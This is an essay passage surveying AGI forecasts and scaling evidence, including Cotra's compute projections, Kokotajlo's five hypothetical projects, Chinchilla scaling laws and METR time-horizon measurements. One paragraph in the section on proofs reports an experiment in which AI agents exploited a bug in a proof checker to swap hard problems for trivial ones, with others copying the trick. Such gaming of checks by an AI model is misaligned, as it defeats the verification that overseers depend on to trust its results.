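Cotra then projected when somebody could afford the training run. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that every two to three years better algorithms would halve the compute needed. Spending on the largest run would grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which she based on past megaprojects like the Manhattan Project.

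A rough calculation shows how this leads to the middle of the century. Over thirty years, twelve halvings of the price of computing give a factor of about 4,000, and twelve halvings of the computation needed, through better algorithms, give another 4,000. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train, so spending 1% of US GDP, around $300 billion, gives a further factor of perhaps 60,000. The product of these factors is about 10¹².

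Cotra's full model gave about an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chance by early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance by later dates, because researchers would have found other ways to build a transformative model by then. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post releasing the report, that the numbers were "very much in flux".

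In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces most of the error in her 2020 forecast to one input. She expected effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates for spending and chip prices were close. However, she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it tripled annually.

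Cotra had based that figure mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could optimize directly for an image test but not for a transformative model. Later research suggested a faster rate instead, because matching AlexNet was an old, easy task on which the simple gains had already been made, while there was still a lot to improve at the frontier. Cotra had said that she had thought about this part of the model least, and the blogger nostalgebraist identified it as a weakness.

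The corrected growth rate changes the date a lot. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵, about 11.5 orders of magnitude, takes eleven years at 10.7-fold a year, which gives 2031. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that updated trends put the central estimate of such models at about 2030. The correction does not support Cotra's step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI, which they say "is assumed rather than demonstrated".

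Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", published in 2023 by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, needs no estimate of what a brain computes. It estimates how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If that length keeps growing with compute, it will eventually reach the length of a scientific paper, and a model that can write papers indistinguishable from a scientist's can presumably do some of the scientist's work. But the approach assumes that the trend in prediction error holds far beyond the scale of any model yet trained, and it covers only work that a model can learn by imitation.

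### Five things to do with 10³⁵ FLOP

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where "OOMs" means orders of magnitude, Kokotajlo imagines that a fairy makes every computer on Earth a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and data links to match. Researchers then have until the end of 2020 to use the ideas they actually had in those years. He sketches five projects.

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, to about the size of a human brain. It practises each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store as much as AlphaStar practised StarCraft, and also learns to predict text, images and video. Kokotajlo hopes that a network this big would pick up general skills that carry over from one game to another.
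- Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model that has 10¹⁷ parameters, over half a million times as many as GPT-3, and learns from the world's text, audio and video. People then write programs in which calls to the model split a task into parts, do the parts and combine the results. An evolutionary search tries 50,000 such programs, keeps and varies the best, and repeats this 50,000 times.
- Crystal Nights is simulated evolution at a millionth of Cotra's estimated cost. To save compute, the programmers start with large-brained land animals, make big brains cheap to feed and scatter the virtual world with puzzles that dispense food.
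- Skunkworks spends the compute on engineering. It spends a million times the usual compute on more detailed simulations, and searches through a thousand variants of each design for a thousand generations. Kokotajlo's precedent is a spacecraft antenna that NASA researchers designed by evolutionary search. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a pair of the contractor's.
- Neuromorph scans a brain roughly, fills in whatever the scan missed with biologically plausible guesses, and runs the result for a simulated year, at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A search then varies the settings over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

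Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability to transformative AI appearing in this scenario. Before adjusting for other people's views, he put it at 99%, because he couldn't think of a plausible way for all five projects to fail. This probability can be used directly in Cotra's model. Her median of 10³⁵ corresponds to 50%, and he calculated that raising that probability to 80%, with everything else unchanged, would move the expected arrival of transformative AI about ten years earlier.

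Reviewers objected that the argument matters only if the extra compute could arrive soon. In a reply to *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021), Kokotajlo answered that he didn't believe it could, and that his argument didn't depend on it. The scenario is meant only to estimate how much compute it would take to build AGI with 2020's knowledge, which is a separate question from how much will be available.

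After hearing from readers, he lowered his estimate to 80%. He took off five points because language models might soon stop improving with size. He put the chance of that at perhaps 20%, but thought most of the other projects would survive it. He took off ten more in case Cotra's long horizons were real, in which case 10³⁵ FLOP would produce impressive chatbots but nothing that could plan over months. The last five were for problems nobody had thought of, which is a small allowance given how many of the gaps in earlier candidates for AGI were found only when somebody tried to build them.

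Kokotajlo was estimating the chance of transformative AI rather than AGI. Skunkworks could in principle transform the world by designing new machines without any part of it being generally intelligent. So the chance that 2020's methods would have produced AGI in his scenario should be somewhat lower than his figure.

### Inputs and outcomes

A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post liked the question but was unimpressed by the answers, because the sketches "describe inputs, not outcomes". Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to much better engineering simulations, and readers have to assume that something amazing follows. The reviewer's best example was Amp, whose evolutionary search doesn't need a trillion times more compute. With GPT-3 and no more than its training budget, a team could have evolved 1,600 programs for 1,600 generations, with 10,000 calls to the model in each run. Nobody had tried this,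 so nobody could judge whether 1,600 generations, or 50,000, was a lot or a little.

Kokotajlo replied that he had run out of time and space, and had hoped that people would attack particular designs so that he could defend them. He was also uneasy about publishing ideas for building AGI. He wrote that he could have made much the same argument with six orders of magnitude more computing power, and that he chose twelve partly to keep some distance from a usable design.

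This reply more or less concedes the point, except for the language model at the start of Amp. There, Kokotajlo could use scaling laws, measured formulas for how prediction error falls as a model grows, to estimate that GPT-7 would have about a quarter of GPT-3's error. Somebody could check that prediction, but it leaves open what the model would be able to do.

### The details nobody has specified

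The critic who worked out what the same project would require for a worm had a different objection to Neuromorph. This seems to have been Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, since Nathan Helm-Burger's *What more compute does for brain-like models* (2022) replies to a comment by Shah on Kokotajlo's post. He expected the builders to get gibberish forever if they simply picked an option for each choice the sketch leaves open, and to run out of compute soon if they searched over all the combinations. He declined to name the choice that would make the project fail, and said that rebutting a list of examples wouldn't change his mind. He felt much the same about the other four sketches.

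Kokotajlo's answer was that neural networks "want to work". Many different arrangements of artificial neurons learn something, so the search would probably begin with brains about as good as ordinary networks of the same size and improve from there. This seems right about artificial networks, which still learn even though developers have changed nearly every component over the years. It is much less convincing about simulated biological neurons, because models of the worm and the fly improved mostly when scientists collected better data.

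Helm-Burger was surer than either of them. He put the chance of AGI within a year at 95% if people had twelve more orders of magnitude of computing power and used it to scale up the Blue Brain Project, a very detailed simulation of rodent cortex with about 20,000 equations per neuron. He thought half a human cortex would be enough, since children who lose one hemisphere to surgery often recover close to normal function. A commenter, apparently Shah again, predicted that it wouldn't produce AGI. Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded either, and asked Helm-Burger to list the ways it could fail and how likely each one was. Helm-Burger replied that he hadn't yet thought hard about failure modes, so it's difficult to put much weight on the 95%.

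### Compute needs that depend on knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, objected to the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary conversations. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and projected when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed on schedule, but strong AI did not arrive when he predicted.

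Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition grows, and how much compute it takes to build AGI at a given level of knowledge. Only the supply of compute follows a smooth curve. Nobody knows how the compute required depends on knowledge, which is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

He was confident, however, that builders who know what they are doing would need less computing power than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row when it recognises something, and it compensates by doing a huge number of operations in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps in a row. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one, so a chip could probably skip some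 of the brain's computation. On this view, the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a good design needs, and an even poorer guide to how much a bad one needs.

Cotra's defenders pointed out that her model does include better algorithms, as a steady fall in the compute required. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued that the report was meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Epoch AI similarly argues that training one giant model with old methods is an unusually brute-force approach, so it gives a soft upper limit on the compute required. A review of *Draft report on AI timelines* went further and argued that the framework doesn't assume compute is the bottleneck, because someone who thinks data is the real shortage can shift probability toward larger amounts of compute and still use the model.

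The drawback of that flexibility is that if a missing idea is the obstacle, the compute needed with 2020's methods might be astronomically large, as it was for AIXItl, and the model would then be of very little use for predicting dates. Yudkowsky's objection seems more damaging to the claim that a design lacks only computing power than to forecasting, because a forecaster only needs the compute requirement to fall at a predictable rate, while someone who claims to have the design already needs it to work as written.

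Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was probably right that the true date is earlier than Cotra's forecast. Yudkowsky had argued that if the existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones before then. But he had also expected a new paradigm that wouldn't fit into a steady trend in algorithms, and Alexander sees no sign of one so far.

### What happened after 2020

The largest known training run has grown by about three and a half orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 to nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. If algorithms also became three times more efficient each year, six years of that would add nearly three more orders of magnitude. Astra's run would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a little over two million times GPT-3's. Developers would therefore have covered about half of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude, or roughly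 the six he said would also have been enough for his argument.

By this measure, AI has already passed Cotra's lifetime estimate of 10²⁸, but nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has happened. Perhaps that estimate was too low, as she suspected, or the effects will lag behind the ability. At the recent pace, AI would reach her next estimate, 10³² for a short horizon, in about two years.

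Language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, even though they do most of their learning by predicting one word at a time, which is about as short a horizon as there is. Some of this ability comes from later training stages with longer tasks, but it still suggests that a system can learn to do long tasks without getting all of its feedback from tasks of that length. That would make Cotra's neural network route that needs the most computing power less likely.

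The conversion into 2020 terms needs care, though, because it treats six years of better methods as if they were a bigger computer. Algorithms produced nearly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and some of them improved what models could do as well as reducing the compute they needed. Developers learned after 2020 to balance a model's size against the amount of text it reads, to adjust it with human ratings of its answers, and, from 2024, to train it to reason at length before answering. Alexander counts this last change, which shifts compute from training to use, as one of only two visible kinks in the history of AI. He considers it too small to be a new paradigm, which is probably fair for forecasting purposes.

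Nobody has tested whether 2020's methods would have reached the same place with enough compute. The ingredients already existed: AlphaStar had used reinforcement learning, and Amp included a model that writes notes to itself and calls itself repeatedly. The advances since 2020 look like a series of modest ideas, like those that kept computer chess on its trend line for two decades, and each was easier to find because researchers had bigger models to experiment on.

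### The five tests

Cotra's report estimates how much computation a training run would need, but it isn't a design because it doesn't settle what data the model should see or what it should learn to do. OmegaStar comes closest to a full specification, since a team could write most of the code with 2020's tools. However, some of the people Kokotajlo consulted worried that a network of AlphaStar's type might stop learning properly at that size. Amp, Crystal Nights and Neuromorph all rely on a search that keeps the best candidates, so somebody would have to define "best". Nobody has a score for general intelligence that is quick enough to compute billions of times and hard to cheat.

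One reason to expect success, Kokotajlo notes, is that neural networks can approximate any function and a long enough search over architectures would find the right one, so the only dispute is about how much compute is enough. AIXItl has a similar guarantee, so this argument can't show that 10³⁵ FLOP is a more sensible figure than 10^24,082. The evidence for that has to come from the comparison with brains and from the performance of smaller models.

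Cotra did better on the compute requirement than anyone proposing to copy nature directly, because she gave numbers and explained each one, though they range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Kokotajlo chose 10³⁵ FLOP first and then sized the projects to fit it. At today's 10¹² operations per joule, that much computation would take 10²³ joules, more than 150 years of the world's energy use. Nobody could train the 2020 design at that scale soon, and by the time anybody could, they would have no reason to use it because they would have better methods.

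AlphaStar was an existing, smaller version of OmegaStar, and GPT-3 was an existing, smaller version of Amp. Only GPT-3 had a measured curve that could predict how a larger version would perform.

The sketches lack data as well as compute. GPT-7 would need 10¹⁷ pieces of text, sound and video, about 300,000 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and Kokotajlo listed a possible data shortage under unknown problems. The searches lack a way to score their candidates. Neuromorph also lacks a good enough brain scan. He acknowledged this and proposed using guesses instead.

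## Scaling up today's language models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals are already building one candidate, the large language model. They release a better one every few months, so there is far more evidence about this approach than about simulated evolution or brain emulation. But the measured curve relating a model's size to its error covers only pretraining, and developers have added several more training stages since GPT-3.

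### The recipe in 2026

Developers still begin by pretraining a model on text, which they divide into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model is a transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017, and it processes each token using information from all the earlier ones. A pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but only continues whatever text it is given, so developers train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers until it follows instructions.

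The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem many times. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success counts for 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure for 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the text of the successes more probable and that of the failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If every attempt fails, all the numbers are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need many problems that the model solves only some of the time. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after pretraining have begun over the past year to use more compute than pretraining itself.

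The same training teaches models to reason at length before answering. A model writes out intermediate steps, finds mistakes and tries again. It usually does better on hard problems if it can write more. Developers can also run it many times on one problem. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This helps only if something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the attempt that worked.

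Finally, developers give the model tools, such as a web browser and a computer on which to run code, and put it in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. A model in such a loop is called an agent. Several agents can share a job, though Genewein and colleagues think that today's teams gain mostly from working in parallel, because their specialization is often superficial. The model's parameters don't change while it works, so an agent can retain what it learns only in its notes.

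Anyone can read about these stages, but the details that determine how good the result will be are mostly secret. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, their mixture of text, their collections of reinforcement learning tasks or how they divide compute among the stages. In 2026 four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this especially frustrated critics who already doubted METR's independence, since METR depends on the company's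 cooperation for access. OpenAI has been somewhat more open. Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196* notes that OpenAI published how much better its pretrained models have become at predicting text over time and asked other companies to do the same.

### What ten times more compute buys

In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and compute. Their formula favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this bias to data from the early part of unfinished training runs.

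Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind redid the measurements in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

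Their law gives the error L of a model with N parameters that has read D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. It's the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. A/N^α is the error from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the error from having too little text. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text can't be predicted perfectly.

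Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the original fit didn't match them. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. Their own fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

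These constants can be used to calculate how large a model and dataset a given amount of compute allows. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so ten times the compute allows √10, or about 3.16, times as many parameters and tokens.

| | Chinchilla | 10× compute | 100× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
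| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Error from model size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 | 0.0366 |
| Error from limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0493 | 0.0324 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |
| Typical probability of the actual next token | 13.9% | 14.6% | 15.2% |

Ten times more compute lowers the loss by less than 3%, but removes about a third of the error that training can remove. Each further factor of ten removes about a third of what remains. With unlimited compute and text, the probability given to the real next token would level off at 16.2%. Small gains per token compound, so over a passage of 100 tokens, a model trained with ten times Chinchilla's compute would give the real text about 200 times the probability that Chinchilla gives it.

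The floor is the least certain part. The original fit put E at 1.69, and the difference between the two values is more than twice the improvement from the tenfold increase in compute. The advice on how to balance model size and training text is more reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately introduced errors into the recorded model sizes and found that the main results held even when the errors were fairly large.

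### From predicting text to general ability

The formula can predict that a future model will have a loss of 1.89, but not whether it will be able to plan, exercise scientific judgement or run a business. The theoretical link between loss and ability is the argument from compression, which holds that a model that predicts text better must have captured more of the regularities behind it. This implies that lower loss should bring greater ability, but it doesn't establish how low the loss must go before a model can do most jobs.

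Abilities can also change much faster than the loss. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 35% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. A tester who records only finished tasks will see a sudden new ability even though the skill improved gradually, and Genewein and colleagues think some reported jumps in ability may be artifacts of this kind. So the small gains in the table could matter a lot, but we can't tell from the law alone which tasks they would make possible.

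Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough estimate, which its author calls speculative, that ten times more effective compute raises a model's ability by a bit more than one standard deviation among people in a profession. One standard deviation takes a median professional to the 84th percentile. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT and 1.4 higher on the verbal part of the GRE, two American entrance exams. OpenAI's early reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation per generation in programming contests.

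Exams predict people's job performance partly because abilities go together in people. Someone who does very well on a law exam can usually also remember last week's meeting. A language model may pass the exam but be unable to remember the meeting, so its exam score is weaker evidence of how well it would do a job than a person's score would be. The scaling law also describes only pretraining. Published formulas for reinforcement learning are newer and describe success on particular sets of tasks.

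### How much of the growth is compute

Genewein and colleagues split the growth in effective compute into three factors. Each year, better hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase a year. If that continued for a decade, effective compute would grow 10 billion-fold.

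Measured in orders of magnitude, spending accounts for about 38% of this growth, hardware for 17% and algorithms for 45%. Some estimates put the algorithmic gain at sixfold a year, which would raise its share to 58%. If algorithms stopped improving but the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 3.75-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take a bit over five years instead of a bit under three.

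A single finding can save a lot of compute. By the formula above, OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute by using 20 tokens per parameter. But most gains come from many small improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

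This doesn't rule out the idea that AGI lacks only compute. An algorithm that does the same job with a third of the operations saves money and time, but a company willing to spend more of both could do without it. However, nearly all the predicted dates for reaching AGI by scaling depend on researchers continuing to make discoveries at the recent pace. Algorithmic progress could also slow if compute stopped growing, because some new algorithms may only become useful at a larger scale, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report*. Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that methods matter at least as much as chips. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain why the company's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before. METR attributes most of the change to AI helping with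 the research.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurement of AI agents is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take.
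3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

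| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new collection with much longer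 tasks.

Growth has sped up. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or grown about 3.6-fold a year. Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, already described the faster pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, since a stage that uses half the budget can't grow tenfold as easily as one that uses 1%. Reinforcement learning now seems to have a large share, but the slowdown hasn't shown up yet. At the present rate, the horizon would reach a full working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028.

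But a one-year horizon on these tasks wouldn't mean that an agent could do a person's job for a year. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like new hires, so they take longer than somebody who knows the project. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that all the tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. METR also mentions a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon. If so, no task would be too long for it, and no particular number of hours would mark the arrival of AGI.

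OpenAI's internal data suggest that the tidiness matters a lot. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the real tasks that its researchers give them. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So an agent at OpenAI has an even chance on a task of perhaps two or three hours, while in METR's tests the best model has an even chance on a task of about a week. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

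In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the two kinds of evidence at a stricter standard, 80% success. He finds task lengths of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for vague or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. People's knowledge of their own projects might explain a factor of up to ten, leaving a factor of three or four for everything else that makes real work messy. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

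Naam seems right about how to read the chart. The criticism rules out the simplest extrapolation, in which a week on the chart means a week of an employee's work. But it doesn't show that progress on real work is slow, because OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Proofs, programs and judgement

Results in mathematics are the most striking evidence for the recipe. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Zvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Genewein and colleagues list other achievements by AI systems. The systems proved that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can produce infinite values in a finite time, and produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers.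 They also translated Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

People or computers could check the results in all of these cases, but METR's November update includes some work that is much harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both samples are small, and METR's researchers are demanding judges of what makes a useful test. Still, the contrast with the Riemann hypothesis is clear, and it fits the way the models learn, because a training algorithm can't reward good judgement if no program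 can recognise it.

A flawed check on AI agents' work can be worse than no check. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the others. More computing power would have helped the agents search for such bugs as well as for proofs.

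### Text, power and money

If developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of Astra's whole training, needs a model with 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens of text. The large public collections that Genewein and colleagues mention contain about three trillion tokens after filtering and the removal of duplicates. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the total stock of usable public text at around 300 trillion tokens, enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is only 27 times larger. If training runs grew fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in about two years.

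Developers can work around a shortage of text. A model can read the same text more than once, learn from video and sound, or spend its extra compute on reinforcement learning, which needs problems to solve rather than more text. Developers can also train models on text that other models wrote. Doing this repeatedly without filtering the text degrades the models. It works better if the output is filtered, as in AlphaZero's games against itself, where the rules determined the winner. Synthetic data is therefore easiest to produce in fields where output can be checked, which are also the fields where models are already strongest.

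Electricity also limits scaling. At about 10¹² operations per joule, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 10¹⁵ joules, or 100 megawatts for four months, not counting cooling. Three more years of growth in hardware and spending at the rates above would multiply the compute by about 50. At today's efficiency, the run would then draw around 5 gigawatts, the output of five large nuclear reactors, and need about two and a half times as many chips as the two largest AI data centres combined. Better chips would reduce the power needed. Genewein and colleagues add that moving data between thousands of chips can become the bottleneck before the chips' raw speed does.

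Spending reaches its limit later, though the estimate is rough. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 280 million hours on a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, which at $2 an hour costs a bit over half a billion dollars. If spending on the largest run kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would pass Cotra's ceiling of roughly $300 billion in about seven years. Investors would have to see very large returns long before then.

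None of these limits seems likely to hold back progress within a year. Infobae reports that METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though METR changed its view several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion.

### Is scale enough?

The best argument that today's language models need only scaling up is their record. In four years, the length of the tasks they can finish grew from half a minute to about a week, without a new paradigm. Models that had only learned to predict text could write programs, and reinforcement learning on programs and maths problems then improved their performance on many other tasks. Models have also become better at learning unfamiliar things, an ability critics long said they lacked. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the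 model "a meaningful step change", both in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to solve them. Genewein and colleagues think the present approach may well evolve fairly smoothly into AGI, with developers adding components rather than replacing the whole.

For that to happen with compute alone, skill on tasks that a computer can check has to carry over to tasks that it can't. OpenAI's rising success rates on its own research tasks are good evidence that some of it does. Those tasks are messy and weren't designed for grading, but they are still mostly programming and running experiments, where mistakes usually show up soon. Decisions about which research direction to take or whether a test is worth having may take months to prove right or wrong, and there is little evidence that the skill carries over to them.

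The case against scaling rests more on this missing feedback than on any shortage of chips. Without a reliable way to score the work, a larger training run has no better target. Genewein and colleagues regard scoring general intelligence, especially beyond the human level, as an unsolved problem that could stall progress. Developers have partial answers, such as training one model to imitate expert judges and using it to score another, or collecting more ratings from people. But such scores work best when the judge is good, and models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

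Another objection, which Alexander Lerchner developed and which appears in Genewein and colleagues' report, is that models trained on human writing inherit our concepts and can't form new ones. On this view, a model trained on everything people knew before Newton would never arrive at general relativity. This barrier may exist, but it would limit how far AI could go beyond people, which hardly bears on AGI. No single person before Newton would have arrived at general relativity either, and the median adult has never invented a concept like force.

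Sarma and colleagues suggest a more practical way to track the dispute, which is for planners to revise the assumptions behind long timelines once AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. The best models are perhaps one or two doublings of task length away from this on METR's tests, but much further away on real work inside the companies.

### The five tests

Today's models are fully specified, since the companies have written the code and run it, even if outsiders can't read it. A larger version is less fully specified, because developers have to decide how to divide the extra compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning, and which tasks to train on. They know roughly what to do for programming, but they are still looking for a training signal for work that needs judgement.

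There is more reason to expect general intelligence from this approach than from anything else a team could start on now. The models already have a very wide range of abilities, which have kept growing with scale. However, the evidence is experimental and is strongest on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Nobody has stated how much compute AGI would require. The Chinchilla law gives a loss for any amount of compute, but no one knows what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI. METR's trend can't supply a figure either, because it plots progress against calendar time, and compute, algorithms and training methods all changed over that period.

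Smaller versions improve as predicted, and the evidence for this is clearer than for any other candidate. Loss predictions are precise within the range researchers have tested. Time horizons have also grown regularly, but no theory explains the trend, and its speed has already changed once.

Scaling up today's language models will soon require more text or a substitute for it, as well as more compute. The approach also lacks a way to score work that no program can check. Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that current methods won't reach human-level AGI without additions such as continual learning. Nobody can tell how much compute those additions would take until someone builds them.

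## Architectures proposed to supply what language models lack

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ben Goertzel have each published a plan for a whole intelligent agent, and François Chollet has argued for a different way of learning. Before judging these plans as designs, it helps to know which gaps in today's language models they are meant to fill and how large those gaps still are.

### What the critics say is missing

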